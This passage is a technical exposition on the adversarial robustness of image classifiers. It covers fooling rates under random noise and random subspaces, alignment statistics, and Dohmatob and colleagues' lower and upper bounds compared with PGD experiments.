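- up to five times, 2.57%;
- up to ten times, 40.57%.

The first two results show the contrast clearly, even though they overstate the noise fooling rate, because a single draw is less likely to succeed than 2,000 draws. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over pairs of classes. On ImageNet, where d is much larger, Sutton and colleagues found adversarial perturbations of ResNet50 for 94.2% of images. Noise up to ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of those images.

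The 40.57% is much higher than the flat-boundary formula predicts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and for noise ten times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary, the formula predicts that 2,000 draws will include a flip for at most 0.02% of images. One likely reason for the gap is that the attack didn't find the shortest flips. If the boundary was half as far away as the attack found, noise would cross it in about 0.3% of draws, and 2,000 draws would almost always include a flip. Curved boundaries may also contribute. The formula explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but it doesn't reliably predict how much weaker.

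Stability under noise also requires some distance between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove this with a model in which the two classes fill the two halves of a ball and the boundary is the flat surface between them. When the dimension d is high, most of the ball's volume lies very close to that surface, so noise flips the classification of a share of inputs that does not shrink to zero as d grows. This share approaches 25% if the noise comes from a ball as large as the one that holds the data. If a fixed gap separates the two halves, the share falls exponentially with d.

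The linear Gaussian example has no gap either, and nearly all of its 1.1% noise rate comes from inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. Its budget stays at 1 while typical inputs get longer, so the noise rate falls as d grows, but slowly. Quadrupling d to 3,136 halves the rate to about 0.6%.

### A case where any direction works

There is also a case in which a small perturbation in any direction fools the classifier on nearly every input. Suppose the positive region is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, everything outside it is negative, and the positive inputs are spread uniformly over the ball. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that every fixed vector of length ε, whatever its direction, flips at least

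1 − exp(−dε²/8)

of the positive inputs.

The proof compares two overlapping balls. Adding v to every input moves the whole ball by ε. The inputs that keep their label are those that land in the part of the shifted ball that still overlaps the original. Let y be a point in this overlap, measured from the midpoint between the two centres, which lie at v/2 and −v/2. Since y is within 1 of both centres,

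‖y − v/2‖² ≤ 1 and ‖y + v/2‖² ≤ 1.

Averaging the two inequalities gives ‖y‖² + ε²/4 ≤ 1. The overlap therefore fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), whose share of the original volume is (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2), which is at most exp(−dε²/8). Every input outside the overlap has flipped.

For d = 784, a vector with a tenth of the ball's radius flips at least 62% of the inputs, and one with a fifth of the radius flips at least 98%. For d = 150,528, a vector with a fiftieth of the radius flips more than 99.9%. Random noise of the same length has the same fooling rate, because all directions are equivalent.

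A random direction was almost useless in the linear example but works here because the boundary is curved and the inputs lie close to it. When inputs are distributed uniformly in a high-dimensional ball, nearly all of them are near the surface, typically at a distance of about 1/d. A random step of length ε is almost at right angles to the line from the centre to the input. Such a step would run almost parallel to a flat boundary, but near the surface of a ball it increases the distance from the centre by about ε²/2. That is enough to leave the ball once ε is somewhat larger than √(2/d), which is about 0.05 in 784 dimensions.

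Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to any compact positive region, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, if the inputs are uniformly distributed over it. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. Then at least one direction has a fooling rate of at least 1 − exp(−dε²/(32R²)). The proof averages over random shifts and uses the classical Riesz–Sobolev inequality, which implies that among regions of equal volume, a ball overlaps most with its shifted copies on average. Some direction must have a fooling rate at least as high as the average. Unlike with the ball, other directions may have much lower rates. For example, a long, thin box shifted along its length still overlaps most of its original position.

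Both theorems appear in the 2022 version of the paper. The 2023 conference version omits them, although its conclusion still mentions the result for compact regions. The proof for the ball is short enough to check in full.

Image data need not satisfy the assumptions of either theorem. Choosing pixel values uniformly at random produces static, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the uniformity assumption could be weakened to require only that the probability density never falls below some positive level within the region. Photographs probably violate that condition too, because a camera almost never produces static. A network's decision regions also need not be bounded, because the network assigns a label to every list of numbers, even those with values that no pixel can have.

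The CaffeNet experiment tests the assumptions behind the averaging argument. Suppose the images with each label filled a bounded region uniformly, and this region had no more volume than the cube of all possible images with pixel values from 0 to 255. For d = 150,528, R would then be at most about 23,900, and a random vector of length 2,000 would change the label of practically every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 10%, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for photographs.

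## What does it mean to average over random subspaces?

The subspace fooling rate FR(V; ε) can differ greatly between two subspaces of the same dimension, as it does between a line along a linear classifier's weight vector w and a line at right angles to w. One way to get a single number for each k is to draw V at random and take the mean,

E_V[FR(V; ε)],

which is the average fooling rate. Only the subspace is left to chance. Once V is fixed, the attacker still chooses the best perturbation in it for each input.

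### Two ways to draw a subspace

The usual choice is the uniform distribution, under which V is equally likely to have any orientation. One can draw from it by orthonormalising k vectors, each made of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. This means going through the vectors in order, subtracting from each its projections onto the earlier ones and scaling what remains to length 1. The resulting k vectors are at right angles to one another and span V. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the whole space doesn't change the distribution of V. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) describes the same procedure as choosing a random line through the origin, then a second random line at right angles to the first, and so on.

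Storing V takes a lot of memory for large images, because it contains d × k numbers. If k is a tenth of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image, that is about 2.3 billion numbers, or 9 gigabytes at four bytes each. Picking k of the d coordinates at random and letting the attacker change only those takes much less memory, because it requires only a list of k positions. In a colour image, the attacker may then be able to change a pixel's red value but not its green one.

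Godfrey and colleagues used random coordinates in nearly all their experiments. They also drew uniform subspaces for their MNIST network under the ℓ2 norm, with similar results. They used only the ℓ2 norm for uniform subspaces because their search describes a perturbation by its k coordinates in V, and if the basis of V is rotated, only the ℓ2 norm of those coordinates always equals the norm of the perturbation.

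### Averaging in either order

Picture a table with a row for every positive input and a column for every subspace. A cell contains 1 if some perturbation in that subspace, within the budget, flips that input, and 0 otherwise. The mean of a column is FR(V; ε), and the mean of all the column means is the average fooling rate. Averaging the rows first gives the same number:

E_V[P_X(d_V(X) ≤ ε | X ∈ C′)] = E_X[P_V(d_V(X) ≤ ε) | X ∈ C′].

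On the right, P_V(d_V(x) ≤ ε) is the probability that a random subspace contains a perturbation that flips the input x. With infinitely many inputs and subspaces, the Fubini–Tonelli theorem justifies exchanging the two averages, because the entries are never negative and V is independent of X. Dohmatob and colleagues use this exchange in their proofs so that they can fix one input and ask how a random subspace lies relative to the gradient there.

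The exchange also simplifies experiments. Godfrey and colleagues draw a new subspace for every image, which amounts to checking one random cell in each row. The share of successful attacks estimates the average fooling rate, with some sampling error, so they don't have to measure the full rate of any single subspace.

The average doesn't show how much the fooling rate varies between subspaces. An average of 50% could mean that attacks succeed on half of the inputs in every subspace, or that they succeed on all inputs in half of the subspaces and on none in the other half. If each input gets a new subspace, about half of the attacks succeed in both cases, so the experimenter has to test many inputs in the same subspace to tell them apart. The difference matters when an attacker controls a fixed part of the input, such as one sensor out of several, because the subspace is then the same for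 every input and the attacker's fooling rate may be far from the average.

### How much of a direction lies in a random subspace?

The alignment of V with a direction u of length 1 is ‖Π_V u‖, the length of the part of u that lies in V. It is 1 if V contains u and 0 if V is at right angles to u. For a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, the shortest flip in V has length m_f(x)/‖Π_V w‖, so

FR(V; ε) = P(m_f(X) ≤ ‖Π_V w‖ ε | X ∈ C′).

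Confining the attacker to V therefore has the same effect as multiplying the budget by the alignment. An attacker with a budget of 5 and an alignment of 0.2 fools as many inputs as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of 1.

To find the mean of the squared alignment, we can keep V fixed and rotate u at random instead of rotating V, because the alignment depends only on the angle between them. Let V be the span of the first k coordinate axes, and let u be a random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The squared alignment is the sum of the first k squares, so its mean is k/d.

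Choosing k of the d coordinates at random gives the same mean for any fixed u. Each coordinate is chosen with probability k/d, so on average the chosen coordinates contain a fraction k/d of the squared length of u.

For uniform subspaces, the full distribution is also known. A random direction can be produced by dividing a Gaussian vector by its length, so the squared alignment has the same distribution as A/(A + B), where A is the sum of k squared standard Gaussians and B is the sum of the other d − k. This ratio follows a Beta distribution,

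‖Π_V u‖² ~ Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2),

whose density at s is proportional to s^(k/2 − 1) (1 − s)^((d−k)/2 − 1). *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves this by writing the joint density of A and B in terms of their ratio A/(A + B) and their sum, and showing that it splits into a factor for each. The standard deviation of the squared alignment is the square root of the variance given in *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*:

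√( k(d − k) / (d²(d/2 + 1)) ).

For k = 28 and d = 784, the mean is 0.0357 and the standard deviation is 0.0094, or 26% of the mean. For k = 388 and d = 150,528, the standard deviation is 7% of the mean. When k is much smaller than d, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is close to √(2/k), so it hardly depends on d.

The alignment itself is typically close to √(k/d). Its mean is slightly lower, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) proves that the gap is at most of order 1/√(kd). With k = 28 and d = 784, the mean alignment is 0.187 and √(k/d) is 0.189.

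One could also average the distance d_V(x) over subspaces. For a linear classifier, this requires the mean of 1/‖Π_V w‖. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) gives a formula for negative powers of the alignment, from which this mean follows. For k = 28 and d = 784, the average distance is about 5.4 times the margin. For k = 1, it is infinite, because too many random lines are almost at right angles to w. The average fooling rate stays finite because an input counts as zero when no perturbation in V within the budget can flip it.

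### The linear example in 28 dimensions

In the earlier linear example, with 784 Gaussian coordinates, a subspace with alignment a has a fooling rate of

2Φ(aε) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below z. Setting a = 1 and ε = 1 gives the 68% of an attacker who can use all 784 dimensions.

If the attacker is confined to a uniformly random subspace of dimension 28, the alignment is typically about 0.19. The average fooling rate at ε = 1 drops to 15%, still far more than the 1.1% for random noise of the same length. Even with k = 1, the average is 2.3%, exactly twice the noise rate, because the attacker can move either way along the random line.

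A larger budget makes up for the low alignment. At ε = √(d/k) = √28, or about 5.29, the product of budget and typical alignment is 1, and the exact average fooling rate is 67.4%, almost as high as for an unrestricted attacker with a budget of 1. Dohmatob and colleagues use the same setting, with k = √d and ε = √(d/k), to illustrate their linear result, and get 68% by treating the alignment as exactly √(k/d). The exact average is slightly lower because the fooling rate falls more when the alignment is below its typical value than it rises when the alignment is equally far above it.

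A budget of 5.29 is 19% of the length of a typical input, which is 28. With k = √d, this proportion shrinks as d grows. For d = 150,528 and k = 388, the average rate is still about 68%, although the budget √(d/k) is 19.7, only 5% of the typical input length of 388.

The fooling rate also varies from one draw to the next. For k = 28 and d = 784, the alignment has a standard deviation of about 0.025. At ε = 5.29, the fooling rate is 61% for a subspace whose alignment is one standard deviation below the mean and 74% for a subspace one standard deviation above it. The average therefore describes most uniformly drawn subspaces fairly well for this classifier.

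### When random coordinates behave differently

The average over uniform subspaces is the same for every w of length 1, because the distribution has no preferred direction. With random coordinates, the average depends on how the weight in w is spread across the coordinates. If all 784 weights have the same absolute value, 1/28, any 28 coordinates have an alignment of √(28/784), and every draw gives the same fooling rate. If all the weight is on one coordinate, the alignment is 1 when the draw includes that coordinate, which happens with probability 1/28, and 0 otherwise.

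These are the average fooling rates for k = 28. The first three rows use random coordinates.

| Where w has its weight | ε = 1 | ε = 5.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all 784 coordinates | 15.0% | 68.3% |
| Equally on 28 coordinates | 11.7% | 48.9% |
| On one coordinate | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Uniform subspaces, any w | 14.9% | 67.4% |

The mean squared alignment is 1/28 in every row, yet at the larger budget the average fooling rate ranges from 3.6% to 68.3%. In the second row, about 35% of the draws miss all 28 coordinates that matter, and no budget helps an attacker who gets one of those draws. A draw that includes several of these coordinates has a high alignment, but it can't offset the failures in the average because its fooling rate can't exceed 100%.

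This also limits when a step in Godfrey and colleagues' theoretical argument holds. They show that k random coordinates contain, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w, and take the square root to conclude that the mean alignment is √(k/d). That is accurate when w has weight on many coordinates, but when w has weight on only one, the mean alignment is k/d, or 0.036 instead of 0.189.

The one-coordinate classifier also shows that an average can be misleading. At ε = 5.29, one draw in 28 fools practically every input and the other 27 fool none, which gives an average of 3.6%. A classifier with equal weights on all coordinates has the same average at ε = 0.24, but every draw fools 3.6% of inputs.

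A network's gradient probably falls between these extremes. On MNIST, uniform subspaces and random coordinates give similar results, which suggests that the MNIST network's gradients don't depend on just a few pixels. This is weak evidence about larger classifiers, because the network is a small convolutional one that takes 784-dimensional images.

### Viable subspaces

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so one alignment describes a subspace completely. A neural network's gradient changes from input to input, and V may be well aligned with it at one image and badly aligned at another. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore define alignment for a whole population of inputs. Write η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ for the direction of the gradient at x. A subspace V, fixed or random, is adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

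P(‖Π_V η(X)‖ ≥ α | X ∈ C′) ≥ 1 − δ.

The alignment is at least α except with probability δ. If V is fixed, δ is the fraction of positive inputs at which the alignment may be below α. If V is random, the probability is over both the input and the subspace, so for some draws of V the alignment may be below α at far more than a fraction δ of inputs. With a linear classifier, if the alignment for a given draw is below α at one input, it is below α at all of them.

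Their lemma on random subspaces states that a uniformly random k-dimensional V is viable with

α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2 exp(−t²d/2),

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). A larger t makes failure less likely but promises less alignment. The lemma holds for neural networks as well as linear classifiers, because the gradient direction at a given x doesn't depend on which V is drawn. The earlier version of the paper writes out the proof. There, Dohmatob and colleagues fix an input, bound the chance that a random V has low alignment with its gradient, and then exchange the averages over inputs and subspaces.

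For a linear classifier, viability leads directly to a guaranteed fooling rate. Every V with an alignment of at least α flips all positive inputs with a margin of at most αε. Subspaces with less alignment have a total probability of at most δ, so even if they flip nothing,

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ αε | X ∈ C′) − δ.

Guo (2020) established the linear result for inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution in a Cornell University doctoral thesis, *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications*. The 2023 paper, which Guo co-wrote, extends the result to any input distribution and, under conditions on how fast the gradient changes, to non-linear classifiers.

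### How close is the guarantee to the real average?

With k = 28, d = 784 and t = 0.1, the lemma gives α = 0.089 and δ = 4%. At ε = 5.29, αε is 0.47, and 36% of positive inputs have a margin of at most 0.47. The lemma therefore guarantees an average of at least 32%, less than half of the actual 67%, and no other t raises this bound by a full percentage point. At ε = 1, where the actual average is 15%, the lemma guarantees only about 5% even with the best choice of t.

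Much of this gap comes from a cautious estimate of how often the alignment is low. An alignment below 0.089 is about four standard deviations from the mean. By the Beta distribution it occurs in about four draws in a million, while the lemma allows for 4% of draws. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, includes a sharper bound as an exercise. For any β below 1,

P(‖Π_V u‖² ≤ βk/d) ≤ exp( k(1 − β + ln β)/2 ).

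Setting β = 0.45 raises the guaranteed average at ε = 5.29 from 32% to about 47%. *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) computes the probability of a low alignment exactly from the Beta distribution instead of bounding the tail.

The lemma's guarantee is much better for d = 150,528 and k = 388. With t = 0.01, α is 0.041 and δ is about 0.1%. At ε = √(d/k) = 19.7, the guaranteed average is 58%, compared with an actual average of 68%.

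The improvement comes from the larger k. To keep the failure probability at a chosen δ, t has to be √(2 ln(2/δ)/d), which is a fraction

√(2 ln(2/δ)/k)

of the typical alignment √(k/d). The dimension d cancels. In the small example the lemma gives up 53% of the typical alignment, and in the large one only 20%, even with a much lower δ. If k had stayed at 28 while d rose to 150,528, the guarantee at ε = √(d/k) would still be 32%, and that budget would be 73 instead of 19.7. High-dimensional inputs therefore tighten the guarantee only if the attacker's subspace grows too, as it does when k = √d. For k = 1, the lemma as stated guarantees nothing, because 2 exp(−t²d/2) is above 1 for every t it allows.

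### An attacker with no knowledge of good directions

The average fooling rate over uniformly random subspaces is the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know which directions the classifier is sensitive to, but who always finds a label flip if the subspace drawn contains one. The closest real attacks pick coordinates at random and test them through queries, as SimBA does, although with a limited number of queries they may miss flips that exist in their subspace.

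An attacker who knows something about the classifier can do much better than the average over random subspaces. In the linear example, the single direction w is as useful to the attacker as all 784 dimensions. A uniformly random subspace of dimension 28 has an alignment above 0.5 with probability less than 1 in 10²⁴, so subspaces nearly as good as w contribute almost nothing to the average of 15%. Godfrey and colleagues also caution that their success rates are for random subspaces and that specific subspaces can probably achieve higher rates.

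Image classifiers seem to have such subspaces. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) confined an attack to patterns that vary slowly across the image, a subspace with 1/64 of the full dimension. The attack still succeeded on every image, and its mean squared change per pixel was only about three times that of the unrestricted attack. On a linear classifier, an attacker in a uniformly random subspace of that relative size would typically need a perturbation √64 = 8 times as long, and so a mean squared change 64 times as large. The attacker may not need to know in advance which patterns work. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* observes that adversarial perturbations tend to lie in a low-rank subspace, and trains a neural network to construct such a subspace for attackers who can't see the classifier's gradients.

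## How does the fooling rate grow with the size of the perturbation?

In the linear example, raising the budget from 1 to 5.29 increased the average fooling rate over random 28-dimensional subspaces from 15% to 67%. For a linear classifier, the margins and the alignment give a formula for the fooling rate at any budget. Neural networks have no such formula, but Dohmatob and colleagues prove bounds on the fooling rate as a function of the budget for classifiers whose gradient doesn't change too quickly.

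### The curve as a distribution of distances

The subspace fooling rate FR(V; ε), as a function of ε, is the cumulative distribution function of d_V(X), the distance along V to the nearest flip, among the positive inputs. It starts at zero and never falls, because a perturbation allowed at one ε is also allowed at every larger ε. It rises steeply at values of ε where many inputs have their nearest flip and is flat where none do.

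In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) call the corresponding curve for all inputs and the full space a "margin curve" and reserve "robustness curve" for the error against the correct label. Such a curve can also be obtained by verification, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes as proving that no perturbation of an input within ε changes the network's output. The largest ε for which this holds is the input's critical ε. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how the critical ε varies over a set of inputs. Unlike a search, a proof can't miss a flip, but the amount of computation verification requires limited the precision of their curves for some networks. They also found that most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks, which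 learn from perturbed inputs, were not log-normal, so a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to reconstruct those curves.

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the fooling-rate curve. The distance from a point x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖_∞ in the ℓ1 norm, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. With w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, these distances are 5, 4 and about 2.9. If the boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the fooling-rate curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 fooling rate jumps from 0 to 100% at a budget of 1. For the same points, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ fooling rates rise in several steps.

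A curve can also level off below 100%, because some inputs may have no perturbation in V that flips them. Suppose the negative region is a ball of radius 27.5 around the origin in 784 dimensions, and the inputs are Gaussian, with a typical length of 28. About 76% of them lie outside the ball and are positive. An attacker confined to a 28-dimensional subspace V can shrink the part of an input that lies in V but cannot change the part at right angles to it, so an input cannot be flipped if that second part is longer than 27.5. The fooling rate levels off at about 35%, although an attacker with all 784 dimensions could flip every positive input. Hardly any input has a part in V longer than 8, so increasing the budget beyond 8 barely raises the fooling rate.

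Limits on pixel values can have the same effect. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the distance from test images to the decision boundary along sampled directions, and keeps only boundary points within the allowed pixel range. It finds such points along at least 40% of directions for an ordinarily trained network and at least 60% for an adversarially trained one. Along the remaining directions, no valid perturbation reached the boundary.

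The fixed-vector fooling rate can fall as the vector grows. In the earlier example, the negative region lay between 0 and 0.5, and the positive inputs were at −0.1 and −0.9. A shift of 0.3 flips only the input at −0.1, so the fooling rate is 50%. A shift of 0.7 moves that input past the region and leaves the other short of it, so the rate drops to zero. The rate returns to 50% at a shift of 1, which flips the input at −0.9, and is zero again for every shift above 1.4, which moves both inputs past the region. The subspace fooling rate on the same line rises to 50% at ε = 0.1 and to 100% at ε = 0.9, and remains 100% for larger ε.

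### A gradient that is never weak

The simplest bound of Dohmatob and colleagues is for an attacker who can use the full input space. Suppose the gradient has length at least β > 0 at every positive point. Then

FR(ℝ^d; ε) ≥ P(f(X) ≤ βε | X ∈ C′),

where ℝ^d is the space of all inputs. An attacker can follow the path of steepest descent, along which the score falls by at least β per unit of distance. The path reaches the boundary after a length of at most f(x)/β, and the straight line to its endpoint is no longer than the path.

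For a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = β, the two sides of the bound are equal. Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the bound to networks with random weights, where the gradient length stays above a constant while the score is at most of order ‖x‖/√d. The bound then implies that some perturbation about 1/√d times as long as the input flips the classification.

This argument doesn't carry over to a subspace, because an attacker confined to V can follow only the gradient's projection onto V. That projection may shrink to zero before the score does, even if the full gradient stays large.

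### A gradient that changes at a limited rate

To rule this out near the starting point, Dohmatob and colleagues limit how fast the gradient can change. Their bound has five constants:

- α and δ describe the viability of V, as before: the alignment is at least α except with probability δ.
- β and γ describe the strength of the gradient, whose length is at least β at all but a fraction γ of the positive inputs.
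- L is the largest rate at which the gradient changes, so that ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for any two points.

For every budget ε up to αβ/L, the average fooling rate satisfies

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ αε/2 | X ∈ C′) − δ − γ.

The proof compares the score with a parabola. Let p be the length of the part of the gradient at x that lies in V, which is the steepest slope available to the attacker. If the attacker moves a distance s down this slope, the score falls by ps at first estimate. The slope can weaken by at most L per unit of distance, which costs at most Ls²/2 in total. The score therefore falls by at least

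ps − Ls²/2.

If the attacker takes the largest allowed step, s = ε, and ε is at most p/L, then Lε²/2 is at most pε/2. The score therefore falls by at least pε/2, and the label flips whenever f(x) ≤ pε/2. Dividing both sides by the length of the gradient shows that the label flips whenever the margin is at most ε/2 times the alignment at x.

If the alignment at an input is at least α and the gradient length is at least β, the slope p is at least αβ. Any budget up to αβ/L is then small enough, and a margin of at most αε/2 guarantees a flip. Subtracting δ and γ in the inequality accounts for inputs where one of these conditions fails.

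For example, if p = 2 and L = 1, moving 1 unit lowers the score by at least 1.5, and moving 2 units lowers it by at least 2. Beyond 2 units the slope may reverse, and after 4 units the score may be back where it started.

The factor ½ allows for the worst curvature at the largest permitted budget, so the bound is looser than necessary at smaller budgets. The factor remains even for a linear classifier, where L is 0 and the limit on ε disappears, so the bound still counts only margins up to αε/2. With Gaussian inputs and αε = 1, this gives 38% before subtracting δ, instead of the true 68%. The theorem therefore gives a weaker bound than Dohmatob and colleagues' linear result, which they describe as a special case of it.

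For larger budgets, an attacker can stop where the parabola is lowest. The theorem therefore has a version for every ε,

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P( m_f(X) ≤ min(αε/2, α²‖∇f(X)‖/(2L)) | X ∈ C′ ) − δ,

in which the guarantee eventually stops growing.

### Why the limit on the budget has to stay

If the simpler inequality held for every ε, its right-hand side would approach 1 − δ − γ as ε grew. Dohmatob and colleagues give a ball as the counterexample when the attacker can't use all the dimensions.

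A two-dimensional example shows why the bound needs a limit on ε. Let the negative region be the disc of radius 1, with score f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2, and let every positive input lie at (3, 2). The attacker can change only the first coordinate. The gradient at x is x, so L = 1, and at (3, 2) the slope along V is 3 and the score is 6. Without a limit on ε, the bound would guarantee a flip at ε = 2 × 6/3 = 4, but the input can never enter the disc because its second coordinate stays at 2.

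No such flip exists, because the second coordinate stays at 2 and the point can't enter a disc of radius 1. Moving 3 units to the left takes it to (0, 2), where the score is 1.5 and the slope along V is zero. Moving further left raises the score again. The theorem's limit, αβ/L, is also exactly 3 in this example.

### A gradient that is nearly constant

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are linear within separate pieces of the input space, and their gradient can jump where two pieces meet. The gradient has no finite rate of change at a jump, so the theorem with L does not apply. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore prove another bound that allows small jumps.

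Suppose the gradient changes by at most θ when the input moves by any distance up to R. If α is greater than θ/β, then for every ε ≤ R,

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε | X ∈ C′) − δ − γ.

The proof starts from the slope along the chosen direction, which is at least p − θ within distance R. Moving the full distance ε in that direction therefore lowers the score by at least (p − θ)ε. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the condition on the margin. When θ = 0, the bound has the same form as the linear one, without a factor of ½.

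The condition on θ is stricter for smaller subspaces. A random 388-dimensional subspace of a 150,528-dimensional space has a typical alignment of 0.051, so the theorem gives a guarantee for a typical subspace of this size only if the gradient can change by no more than about 5% of its length over the perturbations available to the attacker.

The 2022 version of the paper has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of α − θ/β. That formula can't be right, because θ is 0 for a linear classifier and the formula then doesn't depend on the alignment. With k = 28, d = 784 and t = 0.1 in the viability lemma, it would guarantee an average fooling rate of about 64% at ε = 1, where the true average is 15%. The conference proceedings version corrects this.

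### An upper bound for convex scores

The bounds so far show that the fooling rate can't be too low. For a convex score, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that it can't be too high. A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes, as with a linear score or the score for the ball. If the alignment of V is at most α̃ at every positive point, then

FR(V; ε) ≤ P(m_f(X) ≤ α̃ε | X ∈ C′).

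A convex score never falls below its tangent plane at x. When the attacker moves a distance s within V, the plane falls by at most ps, so the score does too. Curvature can therefore only reduce the drop in score that the attacker gets from a given move.

As stated, the theorem is of little use for a ball. Some positive points lie in V itself, where the alignment is 1, so α̃ must be 1 however small V is. But the proof works for each input separately, so one can use the alignment at each input instead of a single maximum.

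The earlier ball of radius 27.5 allows a comparison of all three bounds with the true rate. Here L = 1, and p is the length of the input's part in V, typically about 5.2. The gradient changes by exactly as much as the input moves, so θ = R = ε in the bound for nearly constant gradients. These are the fooling rates for any 28-dimensional subspace, using each input's own p:

| | Drop in score | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
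|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, limited rate of change | pε/2 | 6% | 19% |
| Lower bound, nearly constant gradient | (p − ε)ε | 10% | 16% |
| True fooling rate | pε − ε²/2 | 11% | 28% |
| Upper bound, convex score | pε | 12% | 40% |

The bounds are close together at ε = 1, where curvature has little effect, and further apart at ε = 3. For very large ε, the upper bound approaches 100%, but the true rate never exceeds 35%.

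### Which networks the theorems cover

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that ReLU networks satisfy the condition of nearly constant gradients in two settings. In one, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, the hidden weights keep their random starting values, and only the output layer may be trained. If the network is wide enough and the alignment stays above a positive constant as d grows, the average fooling rate is at least P(m_f(X) ≤ ε) − δ, up to constant factors. The alignment requirement excludes random subspaces with k = √d, whose alignment shrinks as d grows.

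The requirement that the network be "wide enough" is also strong. In a network with two layers of weights, the narrowest layer must be wider than a constant times (log d_max)⁸⁰, where d_max is the width of the widest layer. If that constant were 1, the narrowest layer would need more than 10²⁰⁰ units. The result describes a mathematical limit and can't certify any network that could be built.

The other setting is the lazy regime, in which training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values. For two-layer networks, the theory gives constants for the gradient's minimum length and its maximum change. The bound requires the maximum change divided by the minimum length to be below α. Dohmatob and colleagues don't give values for these constants, so we can't tell whether a small random subspace has a large enough alignment to meet this condition.

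Trained image classifiers usually fit neither setting. Dohmatob and colleagues say they can't yet extend the theory to fully trained networks, and they leave classifiers with more than two labels for later work.

### How the bounds compare with attacks

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their predictions by drawing random subspaces of several dimensions k, running PGD within each, and plotting the fooling rate against ε beside the predicted lower bound.

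The first experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, on Gaussian data whose labels depended on a single coordinate. In one version all the weights were random, and in another only the output layer was trained. The next experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, fully trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 8 apart. The curves average five runs with different starting weights. Further experiments used an adversarially trained LeNet and a ResNet, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10.

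The measured curves lay above the predicted lower bounds in every case. PGD may miss some flips, but every flip it finds is real, so the true fooling rates must also lie above the bounds. Adversarial training lowered LeNet's curves only slightly.

For the plotted bounds, however, Dohmatob and colleagues set θ = 0 and R = ∞, which treats the network's gradient as constant everywhere. A trained ReLU network's gradient is not constant, so the plotted lines are not proven bounds for LeNet or ResNet. The experiments show that a linear approximation based on measured margins and the alignment gave a conservative prediction for these networks, but they don't test whether the networks satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

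The predictions were sometimes well below the measured rates. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the gap to their use of first-order information, meaning the gradient and limits on its change, and say it disappears when the target region is a half-space or an ellipsoid. This is correct for a half-space if one uses the actual alignment, but it is not correct for every ellipsoid. For a ball, which is an ellipsoid, the better of the two lower bounds in the table above reaches only 19% at ε = 3, compared with a true rate of 28%.

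### Very small perturbations

For a very small budget, curvature has almost no effect, and only inputs close to the boundary can flip. If ρ is the density of margins just above zero among the positive inputs, the fooling rate of a linear classifier with alignment a is approximately

aρε.

The curve then starts as a straight line, with a slope that depends on the density of inputs near the boundary. In the Gaussian example, ρ is 0.80. With k = 28, the average alignment is 0.187, which gives a fooling rate of 15% at ε = 1, the same as the exact average to the nearest percentage point.

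Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found that "adversarial error", the loss of accuracy under attack, grew almost linearly with ε in many classifiers of the time. In networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it grew like Aε^B for small ε, with B between 0.9 and 1.3. This held for PGD and for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every coordinate by ε in a single step. It held even for a network trained on MNIST images with shuffled labels.

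Cubuk and colleagues explained the pattern by the gap between a network's two highest scores. A small perturbation closes this gap at a roughly constant rate, and in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 (on the pixel scale of 0 to 255), the second-ranked label's score was the first to reach the top label's score. The error at budget ε is therefore close to the fraction of inputs whose gap is below some multiple of ε. If the scores were independent random numbers, the density of the gap would approach a positive constant at zero, and this fraction would grow in proportion to ε. The gaps measured in real networks had nearly the same distribution near zero as the gaps between independent random scores.

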